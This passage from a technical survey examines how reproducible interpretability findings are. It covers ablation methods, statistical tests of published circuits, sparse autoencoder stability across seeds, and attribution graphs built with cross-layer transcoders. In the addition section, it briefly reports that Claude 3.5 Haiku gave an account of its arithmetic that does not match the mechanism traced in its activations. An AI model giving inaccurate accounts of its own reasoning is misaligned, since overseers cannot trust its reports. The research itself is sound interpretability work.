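| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Insert activations from another prompt instead of means | Lower (statistically significant for nodes, not for edges) |
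| Ablate at every token position, not only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the means over more prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts where the repeated name comes first | Higher |
| Average the percentages of single prompts | Substantially higher |

With edge ablation at specific token positions, the median score was well over 100%. This result is awkward because this version most directly tests the claim of Wang and colleagues, who had described their circuit as a set of edges at specific positions.

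The last row of the table depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The averages are 2.25 and 2, so the circuit recovers 89%. But the percentages for the single prompts are 75% and 200%, which average 138%. When the model barely prefers one name, the percentage can be enormous, and Miller and colleagues saw a few in the tens of thousands. Even for the middle half of the prompts, the percentages spanned up to 50 points, so a circuit that matches the model on average can still match it poorly on many prompts.

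The choice of replacement also changes what a score of zero means. For a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, mean-ablating the whole model reduced accuracy to about 33%, the same as guessing. Inserting activations from another prompt reduced it to 0%, because that prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and so supplied a wrong answer.

Miller and colleagues also looked at Tracr models, which are tiny transformers that researchers compile from a written program, so the mechanism is known in advance. In one of them, one edge carries only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same on every input, so replacing the edge's activations with those from another input does no harm, and the circuit can leave the edge out. Setting the edge to zero destroys the position information, so under zero ablation the circuit has to include it. Conmy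 and colleagues had tested three circuit-finding algorithms against the zero-ablation circuit, although the algorithms used or approximated activations from other inputs, and none recovered it fully. Miller and colleagues had all three algorithms score edges and compared the results with the circuit for the matching kind of ablation. All three then recovered it perfectly.

The choice of ablation partly defines the task. If ablated activations are replaced with their means over similar prompts, the circuit for indirect object identification only has to choose between names, but if they are set to zero, it also has to establish that a name should come next. A replicator should first copy all these choices, including the prompts used to compute the means, before changing them one at a time.

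Miller and colleagues didn't test feature circuits, but anyone testing one faces the same choices and must also decide whether to keep the error terms. Marks and colleagues' single-input variant sets features to zero, so someone who used mean ablation to test one of its circuits would be testing it on a slightly different task.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

A faithfulness score of 87% is hard to judge without knowing what other circuits would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, therefore turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests. Three of the tests are strict:

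- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs.
- Independence: after researchers ablate the circuit, the scores of what is left should bear no statistical relation to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers added to it.

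Two Tracr circuits passed all three tests, as they should. The table shows the four circuits found in trained models. The induction circuit continues a sequence that occurred earlier in the text, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

| Circuit | Inputs on which it beats the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
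| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (later year) | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

The last entry is unclear because the paper's main text lists the docstring circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's edges mattered significantly more than random edges.

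The induction circuit's good results also call for some caution. Shi and colleagues tested it with zero ablation but tested the other three circuits by inserting activations from corrupted prompts, so part of the contrast may come from the ablation method. A circuit also passes the independence test when the test fails to detect a relation, which is more likely with little data, and the induction dataset had only 40 sequences. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their tests miss a real difference.

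The circuits did much better when compared with random circuits. Those for indirect object identification and greater-than were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Ablating any of the four circuits did significantly more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. But this kind of ablation test can also mislead. For the indirect object identification and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating the circuit alone. This happened only when activations were replaced with those from corrupted prompts, perhaps because replacing all of them gives the model's normal output on another prompt, whereas replacing only some mixes activations from two prompts.

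Shi and colleagues removed about half the edges of the greater-than circuit and a fifth of the edges of the indirect object identification circuit with little loss of faithfulness. A replicator who recovers only half of the published greater-than circuit may therefore have found a better one. Overlap with the published circuit is informative only if that circuit is close to minimal, so it makes sense to prune both circuits under the same ablation before comparing them. Random circuits used as baselines should vary in size, because small ones are easy to outperform.

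### How many features two dictionaries share

These tests used heads and MLP layers, which are the same units for everyone who studies the model. A feature circuit also depends on a dictionary, and retraining the dictionary gives different features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. To compare two dictionaries, they used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature in one with a single feature in the other so that the average similarity is as high as possible. They did this once with the directions that the features read and once with the directions that they write. They counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both.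 (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

By this standard, two dictionaries of 32,768 features for an MLP layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. Dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had convincing explanations. For example, one responded to abbreviated names of places or institutions in legal citations, while the most similar feature in another dictionary responded to punctuation.

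In these experiments, agreement between dictionaries trained from different seeds fell as the number of features and the number active at once increased, and it rose with longer training. Older-style ReLU dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK dictionaries, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies had found that more than 90% of features in GPT-2 were shared between seeds, but those studies used smaller ReLU dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose also learned from Gemma Scope's developers that all of its dictionaries started from the same seed. Matches between dictionaries in that collection, which Marks and colleagues used for Gemma-2-2B, may therefore overstate how well independent training runs agree.

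A later study found more agreement even with TopK dictionaries. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 of them on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For a feature with write direction $\mathbf{e}_i$, they estimated the probability of finding it again as

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other dictionaries with a feature } j \text{ such that } \cos(\mathbf{e}_i, \mathbf{e}_j) \geq 0.7}{95}$$

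The average was about 0.75, but most features recurred in nearly every dictionary or in almost none. This matching rule ignores read directions and lets several features share a partner, but one-to-one matching gave nearly the same results. So the difference from the 42% in Pythia more likely comes from the model, layer and dictionary size, and perhaps from requiring read directions to match as well.

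Removing the features that recurred in at least 95% of the dictionaries reduced reconstruction quality and harmed next-token prediction far more than removing four times as many features that recurred in 5% or fewer. Feature circuits consist of features with large effects, so their nodes may be more reproducible than the dictionary as a whole.

Many of the features that failed to recur may still describe something real. Gerasimov and colleagues found that such features occupy a limited set of dimensions, and that these dimensions are similar from seed to seed. Suppose one dictionary has three features along the axes $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and another has features along

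$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}\right),\quad \left(-\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right),\quad \left(\tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right)$$

Both sets of features span the same three-dimensional space, but the highest cosine similarity between a feature in one set and a feature in the other is 0.67, so the dictionaries share no features. Circuits built on the two dictionaries would have different nodes and labels, though the computation might be the same. So when single features don't match, a replicator can check whether the groups of features in the two circuits span similar spaces, and whether ablating those spaces has the same effect.

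The amount of training data also matters. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares dictionaries trained on small samples with reference dictionaries trained on 500 million tokens. The table gives two percentages for Gemma-2-2B. The first is the share of features whose read and write directions both match the same feature in the reference dictionary. The second also requires both similarities to exceed 0.7. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active features.

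| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% / 2.2% | 76.2% / 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% / 16.9% | 83.1% / 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% / 28.9% | 85.3% / 47.3% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, so a dictionary can rebuild activations well and still have mostly different features. The first percentage in each cell is also a weak test, since one pair that passed it matched a feature for medical topics with a feature for mathematical expressions and code. The ReLU and BatchTopK dictionaries aren't directly comparable here, because some of the ReLU dictionaries had around 1,000 features active at once, compared with 80 or 160 for BatchTopK.

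Ghosh and colleagues varied the data but not the seed. In two of their three example pairs, the feature has the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the dictionaries had started from different weights. Changing the seed as well would probably lower the agreement further.

*Position* (Song et al., 2025) argues that researchers should routinely report how consistent their features are between training runs. It proposes the mean correlation coefficient, which measures how similar two dictionaries are regardless of the order and scale of their features. That would make studies easier to compare, but an average doesn't show how the similarities are distributed. An average of 0.8 could mean that every matched pair has a similarity of 0.8, or that half the pairs have 1.0 and half have 0.6. At a threshold of 0.7, all features count as shared in the first case but only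 half do in the second.

A reproduction has to use the original dictionary. A replication should then repeat the analysis with dictionaries trained from several new seeds, keeping the design, size, sparsity and training data the same. Dictionaries can also be combined. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several seeds, built a new dictionary from those that recurred most, and trained it briefly. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one.

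### Splitting and absorption

Changing the size of a dictionary can also change what its features mean, because a feature in a small dictionary may split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Suppose a plural feature has an average effect of 0.3 on the metric. In a larger dictionary, three features might replace it, for plural people, animals and objects, each with an average effect of 0.1. With a node threshold of 0.2, the plural feature would appear in the small dictionary's circuit, but all three replacements would be left out of the larger dictionary's circuit, although the model hasn't changed. A replicator who changes the dictionary size should therefore compare circuits over a range of thresholds and add up the effects of related features.

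Absorption, which Chanin and colleagues studied in *A is for Absorption*, is harder to notice. As Paulo and Belrose describe it, a dictionary may have a general feature for words that start with L and a specific feature for "lion". The general feature often stays off on "lion" because the specific one already covers that word. A circuit for "lion" alone would omit the general feature, and a reader might conclude that the model doesn't represent the first letter. Testing the circuit on many words would reveal the gap.

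Absorption probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement between seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that absorption gets worse with longer training, whereas agreement between seeds improves. More data doesn't reliably reduce absorption either. Ghosh and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on less data often had less absorption than their reference dictionary.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, also saw dictionaries split what seemed to be one concept into many features. They avoid the problem of matching features by comparing each dictionary with one built from known labels. For indirect object identification, the vector for "the indirect object is Mary" is

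$$\mathbf{u}_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{a} \mid \text{indirect object is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{a}]$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ is an activation. They calculate similar vectors for the repeated name and for the order of the names. They then test whether a sparse autoencoder can rebuild and edit the same information as well as these vectors can. Some sparse autoencoders trained on the task's own prompts edited it about as effectively. The labelled vectors are simple averages, so they don't depend on a training seed and can serve as a fixed reference for any number of dictionaries. But someone has to choose the right labels first, which requires knowing a good deal about the mechanism.

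### A failure audit over five sets of prompts

The most prominent feature can change with the prompts, even when the model and dictionary are fixed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* describes a search for features that are more active when GPT-2 small fails at indirect object identification. The search used 300 prompts and a published dictionary of 24,576 features for layer 8. The feature that best separated failures from successes was labeled "cryptographic keys". It was almost inactive except on the 45 prompts in which someone gives "the keys" to someone else. The model failed on 42 of those prompts (93.3%), but on only 7.5% of the others.

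The researchers tested whether the model confuses door keys with encryption keys and whether this disrupts its choice of name. They removed the feature at every token, which should have raised accuracy on the 45 prompts if the feature caused the failures. Accuracy instead fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. This rules out the simplest causal explanation, but several features together, or something in an earlier layer, might still be responsible.

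They then repeated the analysis with prompts generated from five random seeds. The failure rate on the "keys" prompts stayed between 75.0% and 93.3%, but the "cryptographic keys" feature ranked first in only one of the five runs. The seeds changed the prompts and not the dictionary, so this instability differs from the kind Paulo and Belrose measured. But the features that ranked first in the other runs had ranked second, third and fifth in the original one, with effect sizes of 2.90, 2.89 and 2.78 standard deviations, close to the top feature's 2.93. With scores that close, small changes in the prompts are enough to reorder the list. A replicator should compare the whole group of leading features, because a test of only the top one would probably have failed here.

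The researchers also trained classifiers to predict failure and measured the probability that each classifier scores a failed prompt higher than a successful one. This was 0.929 for a logistic regression on the raw residual stream and 0.927 for one on the 100 most discriminating features. The features are computed from the residual stream, so they could hardly contain more information. They could have made that information easier to use, but on this task they didn't. Good predictions from features are therefore weak evidence that the model uses those features, and any such claim needs the raw activations as a baseline.

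The failures may partly reflect the study's strict scoring, which counts any first word other than the right name as an error. "Gave the keys to" has natural continuations that aren't names, as in "the keys to the house". If the model often wrote "the", it could fail on these prompts while still ranking the right name above the wrong one. A replicator who used the logit difference instead might find no "keys" effect, without contradicting the study's result.

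### Dictionaries for models with random weights

Explanations of features also need a baseline. Gerasimov and colleagues report that Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and still got plausible automatic explanations for the features. Such a model has learned nothing from text, but its residual stream still contains a distinct vector for each token, so a dictionary could find easily labeled features that respond to particular words. A convincing label therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model learned.

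Defenders of feature circuits can reply that they have evidence from ablation as well as from labels. A model with random weights has no systematic preference for "are" after a plural subject, so a circuit would have no behaviour to recover. In the faithfulness formula, $m(M) - m(\emptyset)$ would be close to zero and the score would be meaningless. This is a good defence of the claim that certain features matter causally, but a weaker defence of the explanation, because ablation can show that a feature matters without showing that its label is right.

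A feature's label may help to show whether the feature reflects what the model has learned or only token identity. Gerasimov and colleagues found the word "substring" in 38.9% of the explanations of features that rarely recurred between seeds, compared with 11.3% for those that nearly always did. For "phrase", the figures were 4.1% and 32.0%. A recurring feature whose label describes a grammatical construction is harder to dismiss as a by-product of token identity than one that responds to a few letters. A careful replication would run the same labelling procedure on a copy of the model with random weights, keeping the dictionary's design and size fixed, and report both sets of scores. Marks and colleagues showed that their features are easier to interpret than neurons, but that comparison doesn't show how much of the difference depends on what the model has learned.

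## Attribution graphs and cross-layer transcoders, 2025

The choice of dictionary matters even more when the dictionary replaces part of the model's computation. In the method that Anthropic researchers published in March 2025, it replaces all the MLP layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The method produces an attribution graph, which is a feature circuit for a single prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues had already traced circuits through transcoders in much the same way, but each of their transcoders covered one layer and their graphs had no error nodes.

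### Training a dictionary that spans layers

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has a set of features at every layer. Each feature reads the residual stream at its own layer and helps to predict the MLP output there and at every later layer. If $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $\mathbf{y}^{\ell}$ the MLP output, the feature activations and the prediction are

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

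JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimises

$$\sum_{\ell} \|\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} - \mathbf{y}^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\big(c\,\|\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

The first sum penalises reconstruction errors at every layer. In the second, $\|\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|$ is the norm of the vector formed by concatenating all of a feature's write directions. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty comes close to counting active features. The researchers set $\lambda$ and $c$ by hand.

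Graphs are shorter with a cross-layer transcoder because each of its features can write to many layers. Models often strengthen the same information layer after layer, and per-layer transcoders need a new feature each time. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them all to features in layer 1.

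The largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%. For replications on open models, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma-2-2B takes about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and training one with 5 million features for Gemma-2-9B takes about 3,844 hours.

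### From the replacement model to a graph

Replacing all the MLP outputs with the CLT's predictions produces a replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers. Errors build up because those in earlier layers distort the input to later ones. The best replacement for the 18-layer model had the same top token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test covered only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text may well be higher.

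To explain one prompt, the researchers build a more exact version of the replacement model, called the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record the error of each reconstruction, the attention weights and the normalisation divisors. They then add the errors back as constants and freeze the attention weights and divisors at their recorded values. On this prompt, all activations and logits then match the original model's exactly. This match is not evidence for the dictionary, because the error terms would make even a useless dictionary match.

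The nodes of the graph are input tokens, active features, error terms and likely output tokens. An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} \mathbf{e}_t \cdot \big(J_{\ell}\,\mathbf{d}_s^{\ell}\big)$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $\mathbf{d}_s^{\ell}$ is the direction it writes at layer $\ell$, and $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the direction that $t$ reads. The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how the written vector reaches $t$ through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Suppose $s$ has activation 3 and writes to two layers before $t$, and the dot products are 0.2 and 0.1. The edge has a weight of 3 × (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.9. If the other edges into $t$ sum to 1.6, its input is 2.5.

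This sum is exact within the local replacement model. Transcoder features replace the nonlinear MLP layers, and freezing removes the nonlinearity of attention and normalisation. The only nonlinearity left is each feature's own threshold. Removing $s$ lowers the input of $t$ to 1.6, which turns $t$ off completely if its threshold is 2. So even in this model, the effects of large changes along several steps aren't linear.

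This is not guaranteed in the original model. When a researcher suppresses a feature there, attention heads may attend to other tokens, the normalization divisors change, and the MLP neurons respond nonlinearly. The error terms, which the graph treats as constants, can also change. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation because both are exact only at one point.

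A full graph can have millions of edges. To prune it, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these shares, the influence of each node on every other along all paths is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Suppose the output token has an edge of 3 from feature F and one of −1 from feature G. Their shares are based on absolute values, so F's is 0.75 and G's is 0.25. Features that work against the output therefore also count as influential. An earlier feature that supplies 40% of F's input and none of G's has an influence of 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the number of edges 500-fold.

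Finally, people sort related features into groups called supernodes. When the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts. They can be grouped because only the word's first letter matters here. The researchers tried automatic clustering and found that it couldn't produce all the groupings they needed. Grouping by hand involves judgement. For example, one feature in their "Michael Jordan" group responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the basketball player.

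The diagrams made from supernodes are what most readers see. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out necessary but unsurprising parts, such as features that mark a prompt as mathematics. The diagrams therefore have no faithfulness score like the one Marks and colleagues gave for their annotated circuits, which was low.

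### Adding 36 and 59

The evidence for feature labels is best for addition, because researchers can run every possible problem. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each feature was active.

The graph for "calc: 36+59=" contains separate paths for the rough size of the answer and for its last digit. On one path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. On the other, a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 activates features for sums ending in 5. Together, the paths lead to 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which doesn't match the graph.

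The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a lookup table. The mathematical reason for this extra step is that no single feature that reads only the two numbers can detect, for example, every sum of 5 and nothing else. Before the threshold, a feature's input is a sum of one contribution from each number, so the inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 have the same total as those for 1+3 and 2+4. If a feature is active on both of the first two problems, it must also be active on at least one of the others, and neither of those sums to 5.

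To test the graph, the researchers set each group of features in Haiku to the negative of its original value. Suppressing the last-digit features of either number disrupted the whole last-digit path but left the approximate-size path mostly intact. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself and kept the tens digit of the original answer. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92. These results are good evidence for two separate paths but weaker evidence for the exact arithmetic within them.

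A test on different text is more persuasive. The lookup feature's label came from sums such as 36+59, but Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected from the label.

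The researchers also admit mislabelling several addition features when they had only ordinary text examples to go by. For instance, they thought the feature for 6 and 9 was for sums ending in 5. Most features in other graphs have labels based on the same kind of examples, with no complete set of inputs to check them against.

Lindsey and colleagues also tested a prediction from their graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The graph runs from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but also connects Dallas directly to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Swapping in a place that wasn't a US state sometimes required stronger activation, so the circuit may be less general than a simple chain from place to capital.

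### How closely the graphs match the model

These interventions test only part of the graph. A CLT feature writes to many layers, so the researchers choose a last layer for the intervention, calculate the altered MLP outputs up to that layer in advance, and hold them fixed. Direct effects within this range then agree with the graph automatically. If the graph has A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting a word, then suppressing A will lower B whether or not the graph is right, so only the changes in C and in the word's probability are informative.

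The researchers also often need to push features to negative values to change the output. They fixed labels and groups before running the interventions, which removes one source of bias. But they usually try several last layers and report the one with the largest effect, which makes the size of that effect hard to interpret.

Ameisen and colleagues also ran a broader test on 20 prompts, in which they ablated every feature in the graph and compared the changes in later features with the influence the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72. The comparison ignores whether an effect is positive or negative, and some of the agreement may come from direct effects that the method guarantees.

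They then made the same changes in the 18-layer model and in its local replacement and compared how activations shifted. One layer later, the shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Agreement worsened considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects, and the largest dictionaries did no better than smaller ones. Attention was frozen in both models, so the comparison leaves out one way they can differ.

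Another score measures how much of the graph is explained. Since the shares into each node sum to 1 and error nodes have no inputs, all influence on the output traces back to either input tokens or error nodes. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", 61% traced back to tokens and 39% to errors. With per-layer transcoders, only 37% traced back to tokens. These figures are for one pair of pruned graphs, and the errors may include nodes that pruning removed. When a request for malware was written in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled tokens were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't tell what had made the model refuse.

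Because the method freezes attention patterns, the graphs also don't show why attention heads attend to particular tokens. Haiku completes "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally" after an earlier mention of Aunt Sally. The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally" but not why attention heads attended to it. On a multiple-choice question whose answer is B, the graph shows that the model copied the letter B but not how it identified B as correct.

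Graphs also omit inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can help explain an output. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and familiar names suppress them. An explanation of why Haiku answers a question about a familiar name has to include these inactive features. Narrow features also make graphs hard to compare. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

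Lindsey and colleagues estimate, based on their own judgement, that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. In their best-known example, Haiku activates features for a rhyming word before it starts the line that will end with that word, but they found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. When they injected features for one of two chosen words in 25 poems, the line ended with that word 70% of the time. The mechanism is probably real where they found it, but we can't tell from their cases how common it is.

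### Whether the transcoder takes shortcuts

A transcoder can also predict the right outputs through a different mechanism from the model's own. Ameisen and colleagues saw signs of this risk in the Copenhagen example, where Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other over several layers in the per-layer graph but not in the CLT graph. If these features also reinforce each other in the original model, the CLT graph is wrong about the mechanism, although it is easier to read.

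In August 2025, Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, produced a simple example of the problem, even with one layer. The model to be explained computes the absolute value of each input:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned nearly these exact features. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated point, $\mathbf{p} = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The transcoder learned an additional feature that recognises the point as a whole:

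$$\mathbf{p}\cdot\text{ReLU}(\lambda\,\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{x} - b)$$

On $\mathbf{p}$, the correct mechanism needs three active features and the shortcut needs only one, so the sparsity penalty favours the shortcut. With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the shortcut gives the right output of 1 in each of the first three places. But on (1, 1, 0.5), the shortcut alone would give 0.5 in all three. The transcoder has memorised $\mathbf{p}$, which the model processes like any other input.

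The proposed fix is to compare slopes as well as outputs. On $\mathbf{p}$, each true output depends only on its own input, whereas the shortcut makes each output depend on all three. Penalising the difference between the two matrices of slopes (the Jacobians) removed the memorised feature, though some other features were slightly off. Olah calls these results very preliminary and doesn't expect matching the slopes perfectly to be desirable in a real model with superposition.

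Olah also argues that the divergence has limits, because a transcoder has to match the model's state after every layer. This limit is weaker for a CLT, because an early feature can write the expected results of several later layers directly, skipping the steps the model uses to compute them.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a LessWrong post that also became a paper at the conference ICML, demonstrates this with a two-layer model built by hand. The model computes

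$$(a \text{ XOR } b)\ \text{AND}\ (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

from inputs of 1 or −1, where XOR means that the two inputs differ. Its first layer has four neurons, such as $\text{ReLU}(a - b - 1)$, which is 1 when $a$ is 1 and $b$ is −1 and 0 otherwise. The second layer adds the four results and subtracts 1, so its output is positive only if both pairs differ.

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table, four of them for the input combinations that make the whole expression true. The per-layer transcoder learned second-layer features that use the intermediate results, as the real model does. A graph based on the CLT would imply that the final answer doesn't depend on those results, but cutting the connection between the layers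 breaks the model.

The sparsity penalty helps explain why. Suppose a feature that writes to one layer has a value of 1 inside the tanh, which gives a penalty of 0.76. Four such features, one per layer, have a total penalty of 3.05. A single feature that writes just as strongly to all four layers has a joined write vector only twice as long, so its penalty is tanh(2) = 0.96. The post suggests adding up the lengths for each layer instead, which would raise the value inside the tanh to 4. But tanh(4) is only 1.00, so in this example the change would hardly discourage shortcuts. That may be why a commenter who tried it on Qwen 3 models saw little difference in how features were spread across layers.

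The evidence from real language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, a CLT often had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contributions to the top token in CLT graphs came from the first two layers. Shortcuts would produce this pattern, but so would the intended merging of repeated features into early ones. The Gemma comparison is also weaker because the CLTs and per-layer transcoders came from different projects.

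A more specific test uses the MIT software licence, which Gemma-2-2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The per-layer graph included features for lists of present-tense verbs, which were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing these features made the model write "selling" in the real licence. In an invented licence, suppressing them shifted the prediction from present-tense verbs to forms such as "publishing" and "printing". The researchers found no counterpart in the CLT graph, which mostly connected the answer to features for particular tokens. A reader of the CLT graph would conclude that the model had memorised the phrase, while the per-layer graph suggests that it also uses general grammar.

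The licence probably occurs many times in training data, which is the condition under which Olah's transcoder memorised a point that the model hadn't. Still, according to the post, the CLT might be right about this text and the per-layer transcoders wrong. The steering results strongly suggest that the verb features are relevant, but they don't show how much of the prediction depends on them.

One commenter objected that the case shows only that this CLT missed one feature. Another argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy models on values other than 1 and −1. The researchers replied that two circuits can agree on every input and still work differently, just as there are several ways to multiply. That is true, but *Cross-Layer Transcoders* doesn't need this defence, because the CLT in its toy model wrongly predicts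 what happens when someone disables the intermediate step, even on familiar inputs.

Measurements by Ameisen and colleagues suggest that switching to per-layer transcoders wouldn't solve the wider problem. In their perturbation tests, per-layer and cross-layer transcoders predicted the direction of the resulting changes about equally well. Per-layer transcoders had smaller errors one layer after the perturbation, but in the largest dictionaries their errors grew slightly faster over later layers. A sensible check for any important graph is to build both versions and intervene on the steps that appear in only one.

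### Extending the graphs to attention

In July 2025, Anthropic's team also tackled the missing explanation of attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the score that determines how strongly a head attends from one token to another. Before the softmax, this score is $\mathbf{x}_q^\top W_{QK}\,\mathbf{x}_k$, where $\mathbf{x}_q$ and $\mathbf{x}_k$ are the residual streams at the two tokens. Writing each stream as a sum of features turns the score into a sum over pairs:

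$$\sum_{i,j} a_i\,a_j\,\big(\mathbf{v}_i^\top W_{QK}\,\mathbf{v}_j\big) + \text{terms with offsets and errors}$$

If a feature at the attending token has activation 2, one at the other token has activation 3, and the bracket is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge to find which heads need explaining.

In the Aunt Sally example, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. The researchers suppressed the aunt-and-uncle features at "Sally", but only in the attention calculations of selected heads. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts. This required changing roughly 3–10% of all heads. When the researchers froze the attention of the remaining heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough, presumably because other heads had been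 compensating, much as backup heads do in the circuit for indirect object identification.

For multiple-choice questions, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on the right option. Moving these features to another option changed the model's choice. The new graph explains how the model chose a letter better than how it identified the correct answer, because error nodes hid much of that earlier step.

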